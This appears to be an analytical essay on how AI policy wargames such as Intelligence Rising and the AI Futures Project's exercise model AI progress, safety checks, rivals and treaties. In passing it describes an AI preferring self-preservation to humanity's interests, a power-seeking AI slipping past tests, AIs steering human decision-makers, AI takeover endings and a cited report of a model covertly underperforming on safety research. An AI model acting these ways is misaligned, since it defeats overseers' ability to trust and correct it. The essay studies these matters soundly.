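With a at 0.5 and b at 0.2, AI gains 5.4 units in four years. If b is also 0.5, the extra help and the extra difficulty cancel out and AI gains 4 units, as if it had never helped. So people can agree that AI is doing a lot of research and still disagree about whether progress will accelerate. These equations are far cruder than forecasters' models, which treat computing power and research labour separately, but an umpire could work through them on paper between turns.

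An umpire could use the first equation to rule on the missile strikes. Suppose the strikes halve the pace of research in the second year and the laboratories then recover fully. AI gains 0.75 units that year instead of 1.5, and 6.4 units over four years instead of 8.1. The four-year loss is more than twice the loss in the second year alone. An umpire who only delayed the timetable by a few months could reach a similar answer only by luck.

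Feedback also changes how much a lead matters. If one company starts one unit ahead of another and both follow the first equation with a at 0.5, the gap grows to about 3.4 units in three years, though the second company is still exactly one year behind. An umpire who measures the gap in years will let the second company catch up with one successful theft, while an umpire who measures it in capabilities may rule that the leader can now do things its rival can't counter.

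Intelligence Rising also has some feedback. The sample card for a general language model gives the team an extra unit of talent, and teams can spend their budgets on hiring more. Suppose each new level brings one more die. A team that starts with three dice and needs one success then has a 70% chance of reaching the first level, 80% for the second, 87% for the third and 91% for the fourth. Each gain is smaller than the last, and if a team can climb only one level per turn, more talent can't make it climb faster than that. The feedback therefore weakens at the stage where, in *AI 2027*, it sharply speeds up progress.

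The length of a turn also affects how fast AI capabilities grow. If the umpire uses the first equation with a at 0.5, but updates the speed of research only at the end of each turn, AI gains 6 units in four years with two-year turns and 11.2 with three-month turns. Two umpires with identical beliefs about AI could therefore produce very different futures if one ran a game with the long turns of Intelligence Rising and the other ran a game with the short turns of the AI Futures Project's exercise. The first umpire could correct for this by making the later levels larger, if they noticed the problem.

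### A pace chosen for its effect

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they made AI progress in Intelligence Rising "faster than our median estimates" so that players would come away thinking that AI might advance faster than they had expected. They also had a practical reason, which is that nobody can say much about the politics of 2050, but if AI arrives within a decade or so, players can work with governments and alliances they recognise.

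In 2020 Avin and colleagues listed the fast timeline among the game's limitations, called it "in no way certain", and said that they pointed out the bias in every debrief. They said they also chose it because it made the setting more dramatic and because decision-makers would badly need the practice if AI did transform the world within decades.

By the time of the later study, the designers thought their exaggerated pace had been closer to the truth than their actual estimates. They also judged the 2020 tree a surprisingly reasonable approximation of AI progress up to 2024. But while they had modelled a boom in AI products, they had not modelled the sudden success of ChatGPT. Their game also concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while small startups built many of the most innovative systems. By 2025, according to Axios, the game's makers were struggling to keep up with the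 state of the art.

This retrospective judgement deserves some weight, since it goes against the designers' earlier forecasts and they report it with some chagrin. But they were assessing their own work, and they don't list when they expected each level and when it arrived. Nobody else can make that comparison without the full tree. Four good years are also weak evidence about the top of the tree, where the most consequential rulings are.

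Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that playing the game made transformative AI seem possible to people who might otherwise have found the idea too speculative to discuss. The fast pace was meant to have this effect, which complicates using the game to study opinion. A player's change of mind is evidence that the method works on players, but it isn't a separate reason to expect fast progress, even though the designers' later view of the pace suggests that the game moved players in the right direction.

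### How fast has AI progressed?

Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, whereas the designers expected to overestimate it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that level in April. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

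The largest forecasting error concerned open problems in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was that AI would first solve a problem like those of the Millennium Prize in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This is a problem for games in which a panel of experts sets the odds, because taking the median doesn't help when most members are wrong in the same direction. In early 2025, a careful panel would probably have ruled such a proof out of a game set in 2026, while a facilitator who had sped up AI progress for dramatic effect might have allowed it.

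*AI 2027* did better than most forecasts, although progress has been somewhat slower than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to roughly 75% after preliminary analysis of data up to July 2026, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90%. The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66%. Counting each prediction separately, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse guide, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

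At 75% of the pace, a turn that covers three months of the scenario corresponds to four months of real time. The delay adds up, though it would hardly matter in a game. *AI 2027* placed the whole step from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of its pace, the step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and slower growth in computing power and staff could delay it further. The scenario was too cautious in some areas. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

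The best evidence on feedback is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, which had access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

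The headline figure is based largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

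Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the doubling as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is compatible with the 75%, because AI could be behind the scenario's timetable and still be accelerating as the scenario described. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predicted numbers with the real ones across the industry, while METR estimated the current speed of improvement at one company. METR's doubling also differs from the scenario's multiplier, because both periods it compares had AI helping with the research, and it includes some causes other than AI.

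For the umpire, the acceleration matters more than the exact date. A tree that gave one level every two years could have matched the real world up to 2024 and still be too slow now. If a company makes progress in one year that used to take two, a two-year turn should contain four years of progress at the old rate, and more if the feedback continues. A timetable that includes the feedback handles this better, as long as somebody updates its dates when the evidence changes. Neither kind of rule lets players discover whether the feedback will continue, because the designer has already decided that.

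Fast AI progress doesn't guarantee that everything else will change as fast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Intelligence Rising's cards give a team a point of budget or soft power as soon as it has developed the product, and a facilitator who has just announced a breakthrough may be tempted to announce mass unemployment immediately afterward.

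## How do the games decide whether safety work succeeds?

In Intelligence Rising, a team that reaches RTAI, the game's most advanced level of AI, wins only if the system is safe. The umpire usually decides this with a die roll called the safety check. Luck in ordinary research tends to even out over many rolls, but a single safety check can decide the game.

### The final roll

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the facilitators' study, describe the main steps. Teams buy safety technologies with research effort, often at the last minute. Every team that deploys RTAI then rolls separately for its own system, and a single unsafe system spoils the ending. Even teams that have made an agreement and kept it typically still need a roll. As a formula:

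chance that a team's system is safe = S(safety technologies, circumstances)

chance of a good ending = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₖ

Here k is the number of teams that deploy, and the circumstances are anything else the umpire considers, such as a treaty or a rushed launch. S isn't public, and the facilitators differed in how they set the degree of safety. Multiplying the teams' chances magnifies such differences. Suppose one facilitator gives a well-prepared team an 80% chance and another gives it 90%. The gap is 10 points if only that team deploys, but it grows to 22 points if three equally prepared teams deploy, with a 51% chance of a good ending under the first facilitator and 73% under the second.

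An agreement can help by pooling the teams' safety work, which raises S, or by letting fewer teams deploy, which lowers k. If three teams at 80% agree that only one of them will deploy, the chance of a good ending rises from 51% to 80%. It can't reach 100%, because even a well-kept agreement is followed by a roll that keeps S below 1. The designers assume that governments and companies can cooperate fully and still get the engineering wrong. That seems reasonable, but players will see a treaty that leaves a 20% chance of disaster very differently from one that leaves 1%.

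The rules for developing safety technologies also involve an assumption about time. Suppose these technologies follow the same dice rules as other research, and a team needs one roll of 5 or 6. A team that assigns one unit of talent to safety for six turns has a 91% chance of getting the technology. A team that waits until the last turn and assigns six units has the same chance, so a two-year rush works as well as twelve years of steady effort. Real safety research probably isn't like that, since some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones and new researchers take years to train. Players who leave safety until last may be careless, or they may have noticed that the rules don't penalize waiting.

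### Separate dice and shared causes

Suppose Chinese hackers steal Alphabet's RTAI and both teams deploy it unchanged. Each team rolls dice to decide whether its copy is safe. If the system has an 80% chance of being safe, there is a 32% chance that one copy turns out safe and the other unsafe, even though they are the same program.

Rolling separate dice treats the risks as independent, meaning that learning the result for one system doesn't change the odds for another. Independent causes could include one company's programming error or one chief executive's decision to skip the tests. If three deployers each have an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance that all three systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. But a single cause could determine all three results, such as a training method that every company uses or a published safety technique with an unnoticed flaw. The systems would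 then be either all safe or all unsafe, and the chance that all are safe would be 80%.

Real risks are presumably a mixture of shared and independent ones, and an umpire can represent that with ten-sided dice. The umpire first rolls once for the method that all three teams use, which is sound unless the roll is a 10. Each team then rolls to see whether it applied the method properly, and again only a 10 is a failure. Each system has an 81% chance of being safe, and the chance that all three are safe is 66%. If the risks were fully independent, that chance would be 53%.

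The mixed rule also lets players learn from an accident. If the first team's system fails in a way the world survives, the chance that the second team's system is safe drops from 81% to 43%, because the failure makes it more likely that the shared method is flawed. With fully separate dice, the chance would stay at 81%, and a government that halted every other deployment in response to the accident would have learned nothing from it about whether those systems were safe.

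Independence makes the future look more dangerous only because of the other half of the rule, that one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. An umpire might think instead that safe AI systems could contain an unsafe one. For three deployers at 80% each, the chance of a good ending would then be:

| Safe systems needed for a good ending | Separate dice | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 80% |
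| At least two | 90% | 80% |
| At least one | 99% | 80% |

Under the rule in the first row, a fourth deployer would reduce the chance from 51% to 41% with separate dice, but would make no difference with a shared cause. Under the rule in the last row, a fourth deployer would help slightly if the dice were separate. A player who leaves the game convinced that as few companies as possible should deploy advanced AI has learned this partly from the dice. (Some published race models avoid the issue by counting only the winner's safety.)

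### Rolling for the AI's goals

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, chance comes in at the other end of the game, when the person playing the AI rolls for its values. Adler's roll went badly for the humans. His AI wasn't evil, but if it had to choose between preserving itself and doing what was right for humanity, it would preserve itself. In another session, the AI player drew the goals from a distribution that included aligned goals (those that people want the AI to have), misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The rule is short:

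the AI's goals = one draw from D

The designers chose the distribution D. Adler rolled before anyone had taken a turn, so the players' safety work could not have affected the result. He explains the roll by saying that the AI 2027 team, like many AI researchers, believes that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful systems might or might not share human values. D therefore represents everything that researchers achieved before the game starts, and the designers evidently don't think that was enough to guarantee a good roll.

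The players' work can still affect what happens after the draw. In one session they paused AI development and won easily. A pause doesn't improve an AI's goals, but it prevents the AI from becoming powerful enough to act on them. Players can also influence an AI that wants to be obedient. In another session, the AIs' goals included following the "spec", a developer's public description of how its models should behave, and the players used OpenAI's as a reference. To the extent that an AI wanted to follow the spec, it put principles such as human rights first and obeyed its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the model, second. Who physically controlled the computers and wrote the prompt therefore became important during a power struggle inside one company.

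If a company in the game spends six months retraining its AI to be honest, somebody has to decide whether the AI's goals have changed. Adler describes only a roll for those goals at the start of the game. Unless the full rules provide for another roll, the umpire or the AI player has to decide, and an AI player who has spent two hours pursuing a secret goal may be reluctant to give it up.

D also strongly affects any tally of outcomes. A group that runs 30 sessions will play about 9 with an aligned AI if the AI is aligned in three draws out of ten, and about 21 if it is aligned in seven out of ten. Readers therefore can't treat the share of sessions that end in an AI takeover as a forecast without knowing D.

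If one person plays every copy of the AI with a single set of goals, one draw applies to all of them, including any copy that a rival has stolen. The exercise then assumes that the results share a cause, whereas Intelligence Rising assumes that they are independent. The exercise can also have several AIs with different goals, and the umpire then has to decide how closely their draws are related.

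### What safety research buys

Any rule that gives players credit for safety research has to assume how much each advance helps. Suppose three umpires agree that a system with no safety technologies has a 20% chance of being safe, and that one with all six has an 80% chance. The first umpire thinks each technology adds 10 points. The second thinks the first three help the most and are enough to reach 70%. The third thinks the technologies are useless unless they are all in place, and leaves the chance at 20% until a team has all six.

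Now suppose that two teams deploy, with three technologies each and no overlap. If they share, both have the full set. With separate dice, the chance that both systems are safe is:

| Returns to safety technologies | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds the same amount | 25% | 64% |
| The first three do most of the good | 49% | 64% |
| Only the full set works | 4% | 64% |

Sharing adds 15 points under the second umpire and 60 under the third. Players could negotiate the same agreement in both games and reach quite different conclusions about whether it was worthwhile. If sharing also makes both teams depend on the same methods, the umpire should perhaps roll once for both, which would raise the chance that both succeed from 64% to 80%.

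The table assumes that companies can share safety results. But a technique that one company developed for its own model may not work on another's, and the company may be unable to explain it without revealing how its model works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss what happens when safety research is uneven or teams don't share it. They also discuss free riding, in which some teams rely on others to do the work.

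The rule that one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending makes free riding tempting. Suppose Alphabet's system has a 95% chance of being safe and Tencent's has 50%, so the chance that both are safe is 47.5%. Improving Alphabet's system to 99% raises the joint chance only to 49.5%, while giving Tencent enough help to reach 80% raises it to 76%. Tencent's players may notice that Alphabet gains more by helping them, and put all their talent into capabilities while they wait. Avin and colleagues found that cooperation on safety was often necessary for all players to get a good outcome, as one would expect under such a rule.

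The umpire must also decide how much AI helps with safety research. In Intelligence Rising, if a team can assign the extra unit of talent from its general language model to any project, AI helps safety research as much as it helps capabilities research. A different rule could have AI triple the speed of capabilities research but make safety research only one and a half times as fast. A company that divided its researchers equally would then make twice as much progress on capabilities as on safety. To keep the two level, it would have to assign two-thirds of its researchers to safety.

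There is some evidence that AI models can perform worse on safety research than on capabilities research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. An umpire could model this gap by making each AI-provided unit of talent count for less on safety projects, and could keep the reduction secret from the team.

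### Warning signs

A bad roll on deployment comes as a surprise, but in the real world there might be warnings. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes a rule that would add them. Each new model would earn its company money but also carry a chance of being dangerous, with dangers ranging from finding 400 unknown security flaws in a widely used product to wiping out humanity. If the chance were 5% per model, releasing ten models would give a 40% chance that at least one was dangerous. Most failures might be small enough to survive, and players could respond to them.

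Warnings would probably change how people play. Avin and colleagues noticed that players reached agreements more easily after a major accident or when they recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. If the umpire reveals failures only at the final roll, players have less to unite them beforehand, and a facilitator who wants to see whether an accident would lead to a treaty has to invent the accident.

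Companies can also test their systems for problems. Suppose a test catches half of all unsafe systems and raises no false alarms. A system with an 80% chance of being safe before the test has an 89% chance after passing it. If three teams' systems all pass and their risks are independent, the chance that all three are safe is 70%, compared with 51% without the test. The benefit depends on teams holding back systems that fail, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no team delaying deployment.

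The umpire also has to decide what a test can detect. In one AI Futures session, the American companies' tests missed an AI that wanted power because the tests mainly checked for blatant misbehaviour, which that AI would have avoided. In another session, the AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know this and some assumed it was misaligned. A false alarm can also do harm, because a government may shut down a safe system while a rival deploys an unsafe one.

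Some games also track confidence. In one game set in the world of *AI 2027*, the American team has an "alignment confidence" score, which starts at 50 and represents its trust that deployed AI is safe. Trust and safety can move in opposite directions. If a company publishes reassuring results from tests that can't assess its system, an umpire could reasonably raise the score and lower the odds of safety in the same turn.

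### Why use a die?

If umpires decided for themselves whether the AI was safe, they would be choosing the ending. A pessimist about alignment would end most games in disaster and an optimist would end most of them well, whatever the teams had done. With a die, umpires still choose the odds, but once they have announced an 80% chance, they will find it awkward to ignore the roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss using dice to reflect uncertainty about the outcome, and people who have thought about AI safety for years disagree about how hard the problem is.

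Dice also help a group explore more than one set of assumptions. In the comments on *AI 92 behind the curve*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter notes that assumptions about the technology had a big impact on an AI wargame, especially assumptions about when abilities such as superhuman persuasion emerged. Someone replying favours dice rolls for the options that the group considers plausible. A group that plays ten times with the same fixed answer about alignment learns only about the possible world in which that answer is true.

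Rolling a die makes alignment look more like luck than it is. Luck may play some part, since two training runs can turn out differently, but most of the 20% chance of failure in a safety check reflects people's uncertainty. A method for making AI safe either works on a certain kind of system or it doesn't, and researchers who fully understood it would put the chance of failure near 0 or 100%.

The difference matters when an unsafe system fails without destroying the world and the team builds another by the same method. If each attempt gets a fresh roll with an 80% chance of success, the chance of at least one safe system in two attempts is 96%. If the method either works or doesn't, the second attempt will fail whenever the first did, and the chance stays at 80%. Players can therefore improve their odds by repeating a method when the umpire rolls afresh, but when the answer is fixed they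 need to find out what went wrong.

An umpire who wants the answer fixed in advance can roll in secret before the game, write down whether the method works, and let teams spend talent on finding out. The AI Futures exercise is fairly close to this. Its roll ignores the players' safety work, which can make alignment seem even more like luck, but players can investigate the AI's goals once they are set. In Intelligence Rising, the result isn't decided until someone rolls at deployment, so players can't investigate it beforehand.

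A single roll is also a poor way to teach players how much safety work matters. Suppose a careful team has a 90% chance of building a safe system and a careless team has a 50% chance. If each team rolls separately, they get the same result in half of all games, and in one game in 20 the careless team succeeds while the careful one fails. Players will remember what happened to them far better than they remember the odds. In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues used the debrief to reveal any hidden facts about the game world and record players' disagreements with the rulings. A facilitator could also use the debrief to reveal the odds behind each safety check and what they would have been if the team had started its safety research two turns earlier.

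## How do the games decide how rivals and governments react?

Suppose that in a game, the American government bans all sales of advanced chips to China. The person playing the Chinese president can choose China's reaction, the umpire can rule on it, or the designers can write it into the scenario before the game starts.

The rival's place in the model depends on how its moves are decided. If a player controls China, that player's choices are inputs to the transition rule F. If nobody plays China and the umpire decides what it does, its behaviour is part of F itself, and the umpire can change it halfway through the game, perhaps without noticing. If China is scripted, it carries on with the same programme whether the Americans ban chip sales, propose a treaty or do nothing.

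Many games mix these approaches. In Intelligence Rising, players control two governments and two companies, and the umpire decides how everyone else reacts. A country without a player reacts only when the umpire thinks of it, so the choice of roles is an assumption about who matters. Avin and colleagues varied the roles in their early games partly to see how the stories changed when different groups held power.

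Some evidence suggests that players predict reactions better than a lone umpire would. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices alike did very badly when asked only to imagine being in the other side's position, which is roughly what an umpire does when ruling on China's response to a chip ban. Groups that acted out the roles with each other came much closer to the real decisions. But players also need to know something about their roles. In Intelligence Rising, many had at least some idea of what an American president cares about, but far fewer knew what the head of an AI laboratory does.

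### Attacks on other teams

When one team in Intelligence Rising acts against another, the umpire can settle the matter with an opposed check on soft, hard or cyber power, in which the defender's strength counts as well as the attacker's. As an illustration, suppose each team rolls one die per point of the relevant power, a 5 or a 6 is a success, and the side with more successes wins. The attacker's chances are then:

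| Attacker's dice | Defender's dice | If ties go to the defender | If ties go to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 6 | 14% | 37% |
| 6 | 6 | 38% | 62% |

If the defender didn't roll, an attacker with three dice would get at least one success 70% of the time, however strong the defender was. The tie rule doubles the chances of an attacker who is evenly matched with the defender. In a hacking attempt, it amounts to an assumption about whether attack or defence is easier.

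The assumption here is that attacks can stop a leader, with odds that depend on the two sides' strength at the time. The attacker's odds get worse as the leader pulls ahead, because AI products can add to a team's powers. If the leader's cyber power grows from three dice to six over three turns while the attacker stays at three, the attacker's chance falls from 33% to 25%, 19% and then 14% (ties go to the defender). A team that expects to fall behind therefore has a reason to strike early, which may be part of why losing teams so often attack leaders.

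The umpire still has to decide what a successful attack does. Destroying one trained model might set the leader back a few months if the researchers can train it again. Driving away half of those researchers could delay the leader by several turns.

### Escalation and global stability

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen that turn, and the facilitator resolves everything together. A government whose data centre burns down therefore can't respond with an action of its own until the next turn, which may be two years later in the game's world, whereas a real crisis can escalate in hours. Responding also uses up one of its two actions, a limit that Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "attention economy" because teams can't do everything they would like. Unless the umpire steps in, only the world's general condition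 changes immediately.

Intelligence Rising tracks that condition as global stability. An earlier version of the number, "world chaos", which Avin and colleagues call a catch-all for instability, covered harmful side effects of AI, including the possibility that hype about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change. A single number lets the umpire add up very different troubles quickly, but it also makes them interchangeable. If the umpire takes off the same number of points for mass unemployment as for a missile strike, both bring the world equally close to collapse.

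Suppose stability starts at 10 and each strike on a data centre lowers it by 2. The players can survive four strikes, but the fifth ends the game for everyone. An umpire could instead give each strike a 10% chance of starting a general war. Five strikes would then carry a total risk of 41%, and the first would be as dangerous as the fifth. Players who can see the stability track may treat the early strikes as safe, which would be hard to do if any strike could start a war.

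A track like this one limits escalation until stability runs out, and then every team loses. A team that is sure to lose the race does no worse if everybody loses, so the threat of collapse may restrain the leader more than the losing team, which is the most tempted to attack.

### Cheating on a treaty

Players can negotiate any treaty they like, but getting away with breaking one depends on a roll. A team that wants to cheat makes a secret defection check, which is easier or harder to pass depending on the treaty's verification arrangements.

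How often the umpire rolls for detection can matter about as much as how strong the verification is. Suppose a secret project has an 80% chance of escaping notice on each roll under weak verification and a 40% chance under strong verification. If the umpire rolls every turn, a project that runs for three turns stays hidden 51% of the time under weak verification and 6% of the time under strong verification. If the umpire rolls only once, when the project starts, the chances stay at 80% and 40%. Strong verification with a single roll is therefore not much better than weak verification with a roll every turn. Players who conclude that inspections are useless may be reacting to how rarely the umpire rolled.

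A check that happens only when somebody cheats also leaves out false alarms. Real inspectors might mistake a permitted data centre for a forbidden one, leading two governments that had both kept their promises to accuse each other. In the game, this happens only if the umpire invents it. The underlying assumption is that treaties break down because a whole team decides to cheat. Alphabet has its own players, so it can cheat without the American government knowing, but an American intelligence agency can do so only if the umpire or one of the government's players thinks of it.

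The dice settle whether cheating works, while the players decide whether to try it. (Published race models usually derive that choice from the payoffs.)

### Elections, Congress and the courts

The eight-player version that Avin and colleagues describe gave each government two players, a president and a defence minister or secretary, who could disagree with each other. The game represents the rest of American politics mostly with dice rolls.

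A die roll decides the presidential election every two turns, which matches the four-year term. If the party in power has an even chance each time, it will win three elections in a row in one game out of eight on average. Rolling without any adjustment also implies that voters don't care whether AI has made them richer or put them out of work. The umpire can adjust the odds, but then has to decide how many points to add or subtract for an AI accident or a popular treaty.

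The election result matters only if the American government behaves differently afterwards. The same people usually keep playing it, with the same plans and the same grudges against the Chinese team. An umpire who tells them that the new president has promised to leave the safety treaty changes the game far more than the die roll did, but if the umpire says nothing about the new president's aims, the election may change very little. Using a die roll for the election assumes that American policy can change direction for reasons outside the race, while China has no comparable roll.

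Nationalising a company in the United States also takes extra rolls for Congress and the courts, which the earlier takeover example, with its single 70% roll, left out. If the president's attempt, the vote in Congress and the court case each have a 70% chance of going the government's way, the takeover succeeds only 34% of the time. A Chinese government with the same starting odds and no extra rolls would succeed 70% of the time. The 34% figure assumes the three outcomes are independent. A frightening AI accident might well sway the president, Congress and perhaps the judges, in which case 34% is too low.

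Under these rules, American institutions can block one another, while the Chinese state is a single actor. The contrast is reasonable but incomplete, since Chinese ministries and provinces can also be slow to carry out orders. The rules also leave out timing. In the 1952 steel case, the government held the mills for almost eight weeks before it lost. Eight weeks hardly matter in a two-year turn, but they could be a whole turn in the AI Futures Project's exercise, long enough for a government to take a company's model and use it before losing in court.

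### A rival in the script

No participant plays China in RAND's Two Moonshots. The designers set the budget and 12-month deadline of China's AGI programme in advance, and decide that American intelligence has found out about it. They also script the American company that claims to have reached AGI, so participants don't face a company that hides its results or fights a takeover, as a team playing Alphabet might.

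The script leaves many questions open. Predd and colleagues report that participants argued about whether the Chinese timetable was credible, what was holding AI companies back, and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Their recommendations followed from these judgements. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

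The game can't show whether Beijing would have agreed, because there is nobody to ask. It can show what experienced Americans recommend when they face a China that the script has made determined to race. Even small differences in wording might matter. Predd and colleagues describe intelligence reports of a Chinese decision, while Girven, in a post for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, describes the same scenario as one in which China "announces" the programme. A government that announces a programme could be bluffing or inviting an offer, while one that tries to keep it quiet probably means to carry it out.

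The sister scenario, Robot Insurgency, follows a fixed script even if the participants escalate. In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Smith and colleagues, in the companion report on that scenario, write that the participants saw their options as mutually exclusive, since the attack was an act of war if China was behind it, but the United States would urgently need China's cooperation if a rogue AI was. A week later in the game, the participants learn that rogue AI agents were responsible. A committee that had recommended mobilising against China in the first turn would get the same news as one that had recommended waiting, although in the real world the first committee might by then be fighting the country whose help it needed. At the end, the facilitator asks participants to look back at their first response, so they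 can notice the mistake, but they don't face its consequences in the game.

A scripted rival acts as a single unit and can't react, so escalation stays contained. Whether an attack could stop the leader remains open to discussion.

Every group faces the same rival, which is the advantage of this design. If one group recommends a deal and another recommends sabotage, the difference is unlikely to come from a more aggressive China. Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is much cleaner than comparing two games in which different people play China.

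### What players are told to want

When people play the governments, role instructions can set much of how rivals behave, even though no umpire applies them. In the early free-form version of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator told players to pursue their role's goals while respecting real-world constraints. Avin and colleagues also suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening, so a player who took twenty actions would include about two unlikely ones.

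The AI Futures Project has changed the instructions more drastically. One participant played two variants of its exercise. The first was similar to Plan A in *AI 2040*, a successor to *AI 2027*. In that plan, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The American government in the game was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expected the real one to be. It led an agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it regarded both an AI catastrophe and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. Everyone else behaved more or less as expected, and the AIs won easily.

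The participant attributed this to the United States' greater leverage. It had more computing power and influence abroad, and without a deal, it could win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned.

A simple calculation shows how the instructions feed into this. Suppose the winner of the race gets everything unless AI takes over, in which case nobody gets anything, and a pause removes the risk. Then:

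smallest share a government will accept = chance of winning the race × (1 − chance of AI takeover, as that government sees it)

If the United States has a 90% chance of winning and its players put the risk of takeover at 50%, they should accept any share of the future above 45%. If they put the risk at 10%, they will hold out for 81%. China, with a 10% chance of winning, should settle for 9% or less in either case. The two governments can agree whenever their minimum shares add up to less than 100%, so in this model a deal is possible even if the United States sees only a 10% risk.

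That changes if the instructions tell the Chinese players to reject American dominance. If they take this to mean that China must have at least 30%, the minimum shares add up to 111% when the United States is unconcerned, so no deal is possible. When the United States is worried, they add up to 75%, and a deal is still possible. The failure in "Optimal China" may therefore be due partly to China's aims as well as to American indifference, both of which were written into the roles before play began.

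One session of each variant can't settle the matter. The exercise draws the AIs' goals at random, so the two groups may have faced different AIs. Another person at the "Optimal China" session also thought China could have played more boldly. Some of the leverage may also have come from the umpire. In the Plan A session, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. Brazil probably had no player, so the umpire would have decided how afraid it was.

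The missile strikes in "Optimal China" add the assumption that countries can bomb each other's data centres without the fighting turning nuclear. The strikes didn't stop the AIs from winning, but they increased the importance of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. If Taiwan's factories add 3% to the world's stock of computing power each month, destroying half the stock means they add 6% to what remains. An attack on the leader's data centres can therefore shift the contest to the factories that make the replacement chips.

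The exercise also has single players represent large groups. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes sitting opposite the players acting as the US president and a chief of staff, next to a man who played the entire AI safety ecosystem. Real safety researchers disagree about pauses, working for AI companies and much else, and one player can't easily represent both sides of an argument.

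The instructions may not hold for the whole game, either. In the "Optimal China" session, everyone of strategic importance needed AI advisers once the systems were capable enough, and the AIs used conflicts between people to pursue their own goals. An adviser who can persuade a president can change the American government's goals, regardless of the role sheet. The participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise.

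## Which of the games' findings come from the rules and which from the players?

When the same thing happens in game after game, players may tend to choose it or the rules may tend to produce it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe twelve clusters of recurring patterns in Intelligence Rising. They name a relevant game mechanic for most of the clusters, which helps readers separate the two explanations.

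### How the study reached its findings

The evidence comes mainly from the memories of the three facilitators, who were also designers and co-authors. They also had their forms for 17 of the 43 games and written client reports for about a quarter. Alexander Saeri, a co-author but not a facilitator, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Working alone, each then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what kept happening in the games, and how the facilitator's own views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which they put the answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and labelled each group.

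Writing the lists separately stopped the facilitators from influencing each other's memories as they wrote. But the three had been exchanging lessons for years, and for 26 games they had no form to check their memories against. A facilitator who expects losing teams to attack will probably remember the attacks better than the games that ended without one. The study also mostly uses phrases such as "often" and "in quite a few games" instead of counts.

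Looking for recurring patterns also favours the ones that rules produce, because the players changed from game to game while the core rules stayed nearly the same. If two groups behave differently, the difference must come from the players, the dice or the facilitator, but if nearly every group does the same thing, the cause may be either the shared rules or a tendency people have in common.

### Governments that react late

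In most games, companies progressed faster than governments could plan for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead "unless governments take proactive action". The companies' products then generate "concerns", preset harmful consequences that the players can try to reduce. By default, then, governments make policy after the harm has appeared. To act earlier, a government must use one of its two actions on a problem that hasn't appeared yet, while visible problems go unanswered.

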